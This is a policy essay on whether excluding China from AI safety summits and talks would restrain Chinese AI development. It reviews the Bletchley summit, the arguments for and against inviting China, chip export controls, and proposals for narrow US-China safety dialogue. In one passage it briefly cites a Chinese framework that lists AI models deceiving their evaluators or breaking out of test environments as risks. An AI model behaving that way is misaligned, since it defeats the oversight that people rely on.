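# Whether Excluding China from AI Safety Talks Would Restrain Chinese AI Development

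## How China's place at AI safety talks became a dispute

The AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first summit of governments on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. About 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They discussed, among other topics, whether terrorists might use AI to build weapons and whether people might lose control of AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had invited China. Members of his Conservative Party wanted him to withdraw the invitation, but he refused, and China attended and signed the summit's declaration.

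One defence of the invitation was that excluding China would not slow its AI work at all. Three years of chip controls, summits and bilateral talks have since provided some evidence about whether that is true.

### The invitation

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September 2023, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that the timing was awkward because news had just come out that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, though he insisted that he was innocent. Sunak had said earlier that the summit would be for "like-minded" countries. When reporters asked whether China counted as one, his spokesman did not answer the question. He called China an authoritarian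 country and a significant challenge, and said that Britain would engage with it only where that served the British public.

The government dealt with the problem by offering China only part of a summit. The Guardian reported that Sunak might admit Chinese officials only on the first day. Cui Hongjian, a professor quoted in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, thought Beijing might stay away if Britain announced such a restriction. The plan was public by late October, when *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that China would join the first day but not the second. Truss, Sunak's predecessor, told him to cancel the invitation and doubted that Beijing would keep to anything it agreed there.

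China's attendance at the summit was still uncertain days before it began. On 17 October the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and a day later Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed such barriers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, still treated a last-minute withdrawal as possible. Washington distanced itself from the invitation. The American ambassador told Reuters, in a story that NDTV carried, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US". Some in Britain presumed that Sunak had cleared the invitation with Washington first. He may have, since Washington could have agreed to China's attendance without wanting to issue the invitation itself.

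In the end, the Chinese presence extended beyond one official. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as confirmed attendees the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

### Which sessions China joined

On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary and shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Delegates then joined roundtables. Four were about risks: misuse (including biological and cyber attacks), sudden jumps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society. Four more were about what companies, governments and scientists should do.

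That day 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again. The text has no enforcement clause, and it leaves each country free to set policy according to its "national circumstances". China therefore acknowledged the risks and promised to keep talking, which has some value, but it took on no duty that anyone could check.

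Accounts conflict on whether China took part in the second day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that day that Chinese representatives did not take part. A day later, Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) that, according to the Chinese science ministry, Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on the Thursday, although he was missing from the handshakes, the group photograph and the public events. A British spokesperson would not discuss the attendance of individual countries. Horsfall writes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days but were absent from one public meeting on security risks.

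Much of this fits together because the second day had two tracks. In its published programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government announced that Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met "international counterparts" in parallel. The government's roundtable summaries, published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover three ministerial discussions from that day and name only the chairs. Wu could have sat in one of those while Sunak's group met without him. This is an inference that relies on the Chinese ministry's statement that he was present, and it does not fit every account. The first Reuters story reported that China was absent, though it went out before the ministry had spoken. The second story's headline places China at a leaders' meeting, and its text does not separate the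 ministerial meeting from the one that Sunak chaired. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also places Wu in closed-door meetings of government leaders. According to Reuters, the ministry claimed only that he attended a ministerial meeting, so it remains unclear whether Wu ever sat with Sunak's group.

China was not part of the agreement Sunak's group produced to test new AI models for national security and other risks before and after their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, along with ten companies, all of them Western. It is less clear whether China declined to join or was never asked. The later Reuters story reported that China did not agree to the proposal and that the ministry declined to explain why. But when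 a journalist asked Sunak why China had not been invited to discuss testing, he replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had already told Bloomberg TV that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". From these remarks, it sounds as though the hosts themselves decided not to invite China to the testing talks.

China did keep a place in one piece of follow-up work, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), every country present backed the report, which was to be chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel open to all the participating countries.

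Sunak ended his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) by recalling that some had said Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never get an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. China's signature refutes the second group but does not answer the first, who objected that a signature would be worthless. Bletchley is also not a clean test of inclusion, since China took part in the discussion of dangers but not in the agreement on testing.

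### The claim and the three questions inside it

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made the plainest case against exclusion the following week in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, where he teaches. He wrote that leaving China out of global discussions on AI "would do nothing to prevent or slow down China's development of ...". He granted that China's misuse of surveillance technology was a legitimate worry, but thought that rules could not be called global unless China signed them.

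Martin made the claim in one sentence and gave no evidence for it. The word "nothing" makes it a strong claim, since, read literally, a single Chinese project that stalled for lack of an invitation would refute it. Most people who repeat the argument probably mean that exclusion makes too little difference to matter, a more careful claim that is harder to refute.

Excluding China from the talks would slow its AI development only if attending gives Chinese developers something they need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Governments do not hand out chips or models at safety summits, but China might gain information or time. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who broadly welcomed the invitation, still saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to" and then go its own way. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in *Why China’s Involvement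 in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) that taking part in safety discussions might give China time to work on its own AI. On that theory, exclusion would matter only if other countries would otherwise have held back because of China's participation.

**Does exclusion make anyone else safer?** The answer could be yes or no, regardless of whether exclusion slows Chinese development. Allies may speak more frankly about how they test models and the weaknesses they find when no Chinese official is listening, which would improve safety even if Chinese laboratories carried on as before. But if a terrorist group can get help from a Chinese model, an agreement among Western governments and companies does not cover that model.

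Sunak treated China's signature as the benefit of inviting it. A stricter test is whether an invitation changes China's conduct, leads it to share information it otherwise wouldn't, or establishes a line of contact that works in an emergency. If it does none of these, the invitation is merely harmless. Martin could then be right about the pace of Chinese AI, but the critics would also be right that the invitation gained Britain very little.

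Answering the first question does not settle the other two. If excluding China would not slow its AI development, that does not by itself show that China should be invited. Expecting China to break its commitments is also not enough to justify excluding it, unless exclusion would achieve something.

### Talks, chips and models

People also use "excluding China" to mean quite different policies. One is diplomatic exclusion, which means leaving a country out of AI safety talks. These are meetings of governments, or of experts close to them, about preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Trade and chip negotiations are separate, even when the same two presidents conduct both. Diplomatic exclusion need not end all contact, since experts from two countries can hold unofficial talks, called Track II dialogues, even when ministers are not speaking, often with their governments' knowledge.

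Denying a country chips is a separate policy from excluding it from talks. Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and the machines that make them, or require a licence for it. These chips are a physical input to AI development and supply most of the compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Because a company can rent compute in a foreign data centre without importing anything, controls can also extend beyond hardware sales.

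A government or a company can also deny access to frontier models themselves, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer that runs such a model on its own servers can refuse customers from a given country. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

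The events of 2023 show that chip controls and exclusion from talks are separate policies in practice. Within about two weeks, the United States tightened its chip controls and attended the Bletchley summit with China. It again combined restrictions with talks in November 2026. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, and that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks. Because a country can take part in talks while its access to chips is restricted, evidence that chip controls slow Chinese developers is not evidence that excluding China from a summit would. Nor would a failure of chip controls show that talks work.

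In bargaining, though, the chip controls and the question of who joins the talks are connected. Wu told the Bletchley plenary that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the controls. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also speaking to Henshall, described an American preference for restricting exports to rivals while coordinating on AI with a smaller group of close allies. Beijing may well see the two as a single policy.

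### Who meets with China and who meets without it

China has been included in the AI summits that began at Bletchley and continued in South Korea and France. It also belongs to the United Nations and to UN bodies that work on AI, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the UN had an AI Advisory Body in 2023 and, by October 2024, was planning an international scientific panel that would build on the report Britain had funded. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up their own AI safety channel.

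China is not a member of the G7, a group of rich democracies that announced its own code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit. The code came out of the G7's "Hiroshima process". China is also not a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but it does belong to the G20, whose AI principles drew on those the OECD adopted in 2019.

The forum closest to the technical work is a network of government institutes that evaluate AI models. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain coordinates the network, and Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members (AISI, 2026):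 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All but Kenya were parties to the testing agreement that Sunak's small group reached at Bletchley without China.

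## The arguments for inviting China and for keeping it out

Ministers defended the invitation by arguing that part of the danger came from China, so Britain had to talk to China about it. Critics answered that Beijing was repressive, that it would break its word, and that democracies should settle their own rules first. These arguments are compatible, and the two camps mostly differed over how much an invitation could achieve and what harm it would do.

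### The case for inviting China

The government's argument hardly changed during the autumn of 2023. A month after Cleverly confirmed the invitation, Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, repeated Cleverly's reasoning almost word for word in a written answer to Parliament, *China* (2023). Asked what assessment his department had made of the invitation's effect on national security, Scully named biological and cyber attacks among the risks the summit would address but described no assessment. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave the reason most briefly: "AI does not respect borders."

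Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Chinese companies will build frontier models whether or not anyone invites China to talks.
2. Those models can cause harm in other countries.
3. Rules that other countries make without China do not bind Chinese companies at home.
4. Rules without China therefore leave part of the danger uncovered.

The first premise was a reasonable forecast in 2023 and is now close to fact. Even McBride wrote in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* that only a few companies and states could build such models, most of them in the United States or China. By September 2026, Chan judged in *China is scared of AI* that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had models nearly as powerful as those of the leading American companies.

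Huw Roberts, an AI governance researcher, gave the usual example of harm that crosses a border in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of expert views from the British defence think tank RUSI. If governments agree on measures to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons, but China takes no part, someone who wants such help can try a Chinese model. Petropoulos argued more broadly in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless* that people everywhere are only as safe as the world's least cautious developer allows, because anyone with enough computing power can cheaply copy a model from another country.

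This is most obviously true of open-weight models, many of which now come from China. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Chinese models are the starting point for roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The figure doesn't measure how dangerous these models are, but it does mean that a safety rule for Western companies alone would miss much of what people download.

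The gap exists, but the argument for inviting China also requires that an invitation have a worthwhile chance of narrowing it. Sunak claimed only that a serious strategy meant "at least trying" to engage every leading AI power. Whether trying makes sense depends on how likely it is to succeed and what its drawbacks are.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small workshop before the summit at which several experts argued that the chances of influencing Chinese AI policy were good but would shrink. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, described that policy as having a temporary "plasticity". Beijing had not yet fixed its rules for advanced AI, so outsiders might still influence them, but this would become harder as China wrote its own regulations and issued policy statements. Beijing would also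 adopt rules more readily if it felt it had helped create them. There were few alternatives to the summit, since the G7 and the OECD would leave China out and the UN might struggle to make progress.

Three years later, this prediction looks about half right. China did develop its own position, and has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But its policy remains open to the concerns that Western experts raised. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* describes a Chinese standards committee's framework, which lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. American developers worry about much the same things. The framework is non-binding guidance, and Chinese experts may have reached these concerns without foreign help. Still, it counts against the idea that 2023 was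 the only chance.

Another argument for talking to China, which has become stronger since Bletchley, is that governments hesitate to restrain their own companies while a rival's companies carry on. On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, ruled out a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted him but concluded that the administration was obliged to attempt serious talks with Beijing about the pace of development. If Bessent meant what he said, rules that leave out Chinese companies may never restrain American ones either. It is much less certain whether Beijing would agree to slow down. Chan sees little reason why it would, since Chinese companies want to catch up and think that runaway AI progress is a long way off.

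### The case for keeping China out

Truss wrote to Sunak on 26 October 2023, the day of his speech. According to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she objected that the Chinese state had used technology to help oppress millions of people, and that it saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also thought China's attitude to international law made its promises worthless. Chatham House noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. As a precedent, she cited Dowden's decision in 2020, when he was digital secretary, to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks.

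The removal of Huawei's equipment from British networks is a good precedent for restricting Chinese AI products, but it has little bearing on whether to discuss those products with the Chinese government. Removing the equipment also removed whatever danger it posed to the networks, whereas excluding Chinese officials from talks does not remove Chinese models from anyone's computer.

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing has sanctioned, opposed Chinese attendance even before Cleverly confirmed the invitation, as he told Channel 4 News (2023). HuffPost UK quoted him as saying that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak". He also wanted the summit to discuss the threat from China itself, which would have been very difficult with a Chinese vice minister in the room. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported this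 demand and called it ridiculous.

Air Street Press, published by the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, made the fullest case for keeping China out. It argued that China regulates AI mainly to keep political control. Its evidence included China's 2022 rules on AI-generated media, which refer to "correct political direction", and later rules that require generated content to reflect socialist values. It also argued that China habitually breaks or bends international arrangements. Its examples included the market-opening promises China made on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 and its conduct in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body for telecoms.

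Air Street's last argument was that the timing was wrong, because experts in democratic countries had not yet agreed on what they wanted to govern. Some cared most about catastrophe, some about fair and sustainable use, and others about wider access to AI. They also disagreed about which existing institution to copy, with candidates as different as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's climate panel. Air Street thought it reckless to invite "a motivated adversary with a clear philosophy" into such an unsettled discussion, and wanted a forum of like-minded countries first.

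The critics raised four objections that people often conflate: China would not comply with what it signed, an invitation would legitimize a repressive state, China's presence would weaken the agenda, and Chinese officials might learn things that Britain and its allies would prefer to keep to themselves.

### Non-compliance

If Truss was right that China would ignore anything it signed, it would presumably also ignore a document it had not signed. Chinese companies would then behave the same way whether or not their government attended. Her assumption is a good reason not to rely on China's signature, but it is not by itself a reason to refuse it.

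Cheating does damage when other countries have given something up in return for the promise. If Western governments limited their own companies in exchange for Chinese limits, and China then cheated in secret, the Western countries would be worse off than with no deal. Truss's objection is therefore strongest against the agreements that would do the most good. Supporters of the invitation could dismiss it in 2023 only because the Bletchley declaration required so little of the countries that signed it.

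Petropoulos compared shutting China out of AI talks to disinviting the Soviet Union from nuclear arms talks. The comparison shows that governments can usefully negotiate with an adversary they distrust, but not that they can check what the adversary does afterwards. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who favours talks, points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that arms control depends on transparency and restraint, which Beijing hesitates to offer. He cites the pledge that China and the United States made in 2015 not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Whether a government had broken the pledge depended on its intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. That wording would have been hard to enforce against any country, so the drafting was partly at fault.

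Some advocates of talks no longer rely on trust. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argued against any package deal. On this view, talks are meant to show each government what the other fears and how it is responding, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse to race ahead. Truss's objection has much less force against such talks because they involve no promise to break. But officials can still mislead each other about their fears, and a government that learned only what its rival wanted it to learn might be worse informed than before.

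### Legitimacy

Truss was disturbed that Britain would welcome representatives of a state that used technology for repression. Air Street pointed to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities have used AI to repress the Uighurs. This objection is moral and does not depend on what the talks would achieve. A person could expect them to make a terrorist attack less likely and still think that Britain should not treat that government as a partner on the safe use of AI.

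In the RUSI collection, the philosopher John Tasioulas replied, in effect, that the stakes justify it. He wanted treaties to restrict uses of AI that could threaten life on a massive scale, and he thought getting them required dealing pragmatically with states that are not liberal democracies. His reply persuades only if talks have a real prospect of leading to such treaties. If a summit produces little more than a declaration, the moral objection remains and there is less benefit to weigh against it.

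China already sits on the UN Security Council, so an invitation to one technology summit cannot have added much to its legitimacy. But Beijing could still use the invitation at home and abroad, roughly as Duncan Smith had feared, though on a small scale. China Daily credited the organisers with not "adopting an ostrich policy", and in the same article dismissed his complaint about surveillance as groundless.

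Another argument against exclusion is that it weakens the legitimacy of the countries doing the excluding. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies should lead on AI governance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that democracies have standing as rule-makers because others can help create their rules, and that they weaken this standing when they design governance to exclude. Their standing matters most with uncommitted countries. Bob Seely, the Conservative MP, told Forrest and Devlin that open and closed societies would compete for countries "in the middle", and named India, the Middle East and South America. A government in one of those places might see a Chinese minister on a British stage as an endorsement of China, but it might also see rules from a club of rich democracies as an imposition.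 Nobody in this dispute offered evidence on which impression would be stronger.

Excluding China from a Western summit would not have stopped it from hosting its own international meetings, either. Air Street itself described the World Internet Conference, which China set up to promote state control of the internet. At the first conference, the organisers slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight and gave them until eight in the morning to object.

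### A weaker agenda

A declaration that every country present has to sign can contain only what the most reluctant of them will accept. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the body that China has proposed, describes this as a choice between a smaller, more cohesive group of like-minded countries and a broad coalition with thinner shared norms. The OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe tie AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while Beijing's proposals emphasize sovereignty, equality and development. A text acceptable to both sides has to be vaguer about the purpose of AI governance.

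Some evidence suggests that the shared ground is narrow. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared American and Chinese documents and found that most of their approaches to governance overlapped only moderately or weakly. The documents overlapped strongly on using AI for safety, for instance to spot cyber threats. That is a useful topic, but very different from binding rules for developers.

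Yet China's presence does not seem to have shifted the Bletchley summit towards Beijing's priorities. The WAICO study gives institutions negative scores if they are oriented towards rights and safety, and positive scores if they are oriented towards sovereignty and development. China's proposed organisation scores +2. The Bletchley summit and the network of AI safety institutes both score −1, although China attended the summit and does not belong to the network. These scores are crude, and a text can become less detailed without changing its orientation, but the scores do not support the fear that China would hijack the discussion.

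Air Street based that fear on the ITU, where China had pressed for an internet protocol that would let network operators read and block traffic. Air Street also described Chinese pressure on company delegates, who had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted. But it added that many of China's efforts had failed because democracies rallied to block them, which they did while China was a member. A coalition that prepares can evidently protect an agenda without expelling anyone. This may be harder at a summit that works by consensus, because the coalition can't outvote China there.

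Roberts answered the demand for a like-minded forum by pointing to several that already existed. The G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI were all making progress without China. He expected AI governance to consist of many separate agreements about particular harms and technologies, and allies could pursue most of them in those forums. He made an exception for frontier AI, where he thought China's absence was too dangerous. These forums had not settled the basic questions, as Air Street might reply, but the G7 had at least published its code of conduct for developers by the time Bletchley opened.

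One attendee at the GovAI workshop opposed inviting China because it might make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim listed the drawbacks as discord, less candid discussion and the possible reluctance of other governments to take part. Air Street reported that the European Union, the United States and Japan had all objected to China's presence, but all three came and joined the agreement on testing. Garfinkel and Heim had expected smaller side meetings to reduce these problems, and the second day at Bletchley worked in much that way.

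### Leakage of information

Seely worried that China would watch the others and then act independently. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, answered this kind of concern in an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister*. He said the summit was about safety and "absolutely not" about technical innovations, which Britain would share only with its allies. He also thought it would be unsafe for China and the rest of the world to have different methods of ensuring safety.

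His distinction works well enough for a plenary of ministers but is harder to apply to technical work. If a government laboratory found a way to make a model give advice on weapons, a full account of the method would help other developers fix the flaw, but it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Allies therefore have good reason to keep such results within a small group. This applies to much of what the testing institutes do, but to very little of what ministers say in public.

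Most talks probably reveal little that Chinese researchers cannot already find out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries and also write AI safety papers together.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argue that talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Only five of China's ten leading model developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures cited by The Korea Times. A Western government that refuses all talks protects its own secrets but knows less about those companies.

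### Why disproving the slowing claim does not settle the matter

Of the four objections, only leakage has much to do with the speed of Chinese AI. If China learned something useful at a summit, excluding it might slow its progress slightly. The objections about non-compliance, legitimacy and a weaker agenda are equally strong whether or not exclusion slows Chinese AI.

Air Street's case against inviting China drew on censorship, trade rules and internet standards, but it never claimed that exclusion would hold back a Chinese laboratory. Neither did the published objections of Truss and Duncan Smith. Ciaran Martin wrote in his Blavatnik School of Government essay that exclusion would do nothing to slow China's development. He was probably close to the truth, but he was answering a claim that these opponents had not made. To answer Air Street, he would have had to show that democracies could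 agree on just as much with China present, or that whatever they might agree on without China was not worth having. His other point, that no rules deserve the name "global" without Beijing's signature, does not do this, because Air Street thought global rules were unrealistic and did not want them yet.

The same is true of more recent versions of the allies-first view. In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. It wants to keep China behind, but it attributes the democracies' lead mainly to compute, so it would preserve that lead by controlling chips rather than by excluding China from summits. Garfinkel and Heim doubted that chip controls would do more than delay China's ability to build high-risk models. Someone could accept or reject either view of chip controls and still be undecided about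 who should attend a summit.

The Bletchley testing deal is the best evidence that keeping China out of the room produced better agreements. It committed its parties to testing actual models, whereas the declaration contained little more than a call for further talk. Sunak credited the testing deal to "like-minded governments and AI companies". This supports Air Street's view of where concrete work gets done. It also undermines Air Street's conclusion, because the allies needed only a separate room at a summit that China was attending. They might have agreed on more with both days to themselves, but there is no way to check.

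Air Street and the GovAI workshop disagreed most directly about when to include China. Air Street wanted democracies to agree first and thought China could only confuse them. Several of the workshop's experts thought China would reject principles that Western governments had already started to write. The Bletchley summit could not test either prediction because its hosts tried both approaches within two days.

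### What allies can do about a danger that arises elsewhere

An agreement among allies can cover American developers, who still make many of the most capable models. It can also cover some foreign products, since governments can set conditions for companies that sell in their markets. Martin noted that the European Union had made American technology firms follow rules they disliked, and in principle allies could do the same to a Chinese company that offered an AI service to their citizens.

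Allies can also prepare for models they do not control. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* argues that the United States has to study what its most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI and how to counter it. It adds that governments need to be able to evaluate open-weight models themselves before anyone deploys them. None of this requires Beijing's consent. If British and American testers find that a Chinese model makes some kind of cyberattack easier, the two governments can warn hospitals and repair software even if China never admits the problem.

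But an allied agreement cannot make a Chinese developer add safeguards to a model before publishing it. If the model is open-weight, a terrorist in a third country can run a copy on rented or stolen computers, and allies can then only limit the damage. Unless Beijing tells them, allies also have to rely on their own intelligence to learn of a serious accident inside a Chinese laboratory. The premises behind the invitation are convincing for these dangers, and Air Street's essay does little to rebut them.

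Inviting China to the talks may not lead it to share information about serious AI incidents. Air Street cited research that describes the Chinese Communist Party's habit of burying bad news as "disaster amnesia", with the four-month cover-up of the SARS outbreak in 2002 as an example. The Trivium podcast's analysts think Beijing takes AI risk seriously, but they also suggest that after a major security incident China would not share what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them before the planned channel between Washington and Beijing could work.

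The Hoover Institution recommends three circles of cooperation: a core of allies for defence, a group of the countries that produce AI, and a wider community of those worried about the risks. China would presumably belong in the second and third. This arrangement meets most of Air Street's concerns about candour while still letting allies raise with China the dangers they cannot handle alone. Governments would still have to decide which subjects belong in which circle, and the right division is not obvious.

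## The case for narrow talks backed by chip controls

One proposal is for Washington to discuss a few extreme dangers with Beijing while keeping chips off the agenda and tightening chip controls. On this view, including China in the talks would not restrain its AI development, but there is little reason to exclude it, because Washington's leverage comes from the supply of chips.

Chris McGuire made this argument most fully in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He led policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council and was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term.

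### Why McGuire expects Beijing to refuse limits

McGuire argues that if a non-state actor, such as a terrorist group, used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic for both Americans and Chinese. He thinks only cooperation can deal with this danger in the long run. But he doubts that it matters much to China's leaders now, because their main fear is falling further behind the United States. He put the gap at eight months, which they believe they can close. Any agreement that held Chinese laboratories back would therefore work against their main goal of catching up.

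Part of McGuire's evidence is the first official US-China meeting on AI, in 2024, where the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He infers that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. The complaints show how much the controls mattered to Beijing, but a government that wanted both chips and safety would have complained too. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, came closer to McGuire's view when he suggested that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the United States does. He called the idea "half-baked", and Julian Gewirtz, Biden's former senior director for China at the National Security Council, told him it was a bad take.

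McGuire then argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts. He writes that leading strategists in China's military have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Officials who read history this way will assume a proposed limit on AI is meant to keep the leading country ahead.

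McGuire traces some of this distrust to Chinese leaders having no memory of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Before then, he writes, their nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance. In 1963 they agreed on a hotline for emergencies and a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He believes the crisis left American and Russian leaders with a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

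In 2024 China and the United States agreed that a human, and never an AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This seems to count against McGuire's view, but he calls the agreement sensible and probably unique, because he can think of no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a broader agreement, described by Treasury Secretary Bessent after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account quoted there was vaguer and referred to keeping AI under human control. Even under Bessent's version, a commander could let AI do most of the work as long as a person stayed involved, so neither military would have to give up much.

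### His three options

If talks alone cannot change Beijing's mind, Washington has to change the conditions in which Beijing decides. McGuire sees three ways to do this:

1. Loosen the chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises and does not use its new abilities against the United States.
2. Apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in the controls, so that the American lead grows.
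3. Leave things as they are and wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to have the effect that the Cuban crisis had.

McGuire recommends maximum pressure because, he argues, the alternatives gamble on China's goodwill or on a catastrophe. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American technology. He estimates that closing all these routes could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

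McGuire argues that a China that far behind would sign an agreement because it would be afraid of American AI. It would accept limits on its own models in exchange for even modest limits on American ones. In his view, China would also keep its word, since the United States could use its better AI to catch and punish cheating. Chips would not be part of the deal, and McGuire wants American officials to refuse to discuss export controls in the AI talks at all.

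In the meantime, he expects the talks to produce little beyond working relationships and some groundwork for later. He advised Trump to go to Beijing to create the conditions for a future agreement, without trying to reach one there.

### What officials can discuss without helping Chinese developers

Restricting talks to safety does not stop useful technology from leaking, because much safety technology also makes AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this can happen. Some methods directly improve both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce higher-rated answers. The method works equally well whether the raters prefer free speech or Communist Party ideology.

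Developers can also train models on tests, so a set of problems that measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can help teach a model to do so. Research on the inner workings of models is mainly meant to check that they are safe, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips, so an exchange about safety could undo a little of what the chip controls achieve.

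RAND also raises the concern that sharing safety techniques might make Chinese AI reliable enough to be used in military systems where a failure could start a crisis. It gives an example from nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the United States shared the technology of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. It did not share it with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better. RAND grants that Chinese researchers will probably discover most AI safety techniques themselves, but even a few months' delay could matter if AI is advancing quickly.

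RAND considers other subjects less risky:

- how companies and governments manage risk, including commitments to take a given precaution if a model reaches a given ability;
- "red lines", meaning the abilities or behaviour that should cause alarm;
- how to set up and run a government safety institute;
- how to report accidents.

The United States might learn more about accident reporting from China than China would learn from it. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of accident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

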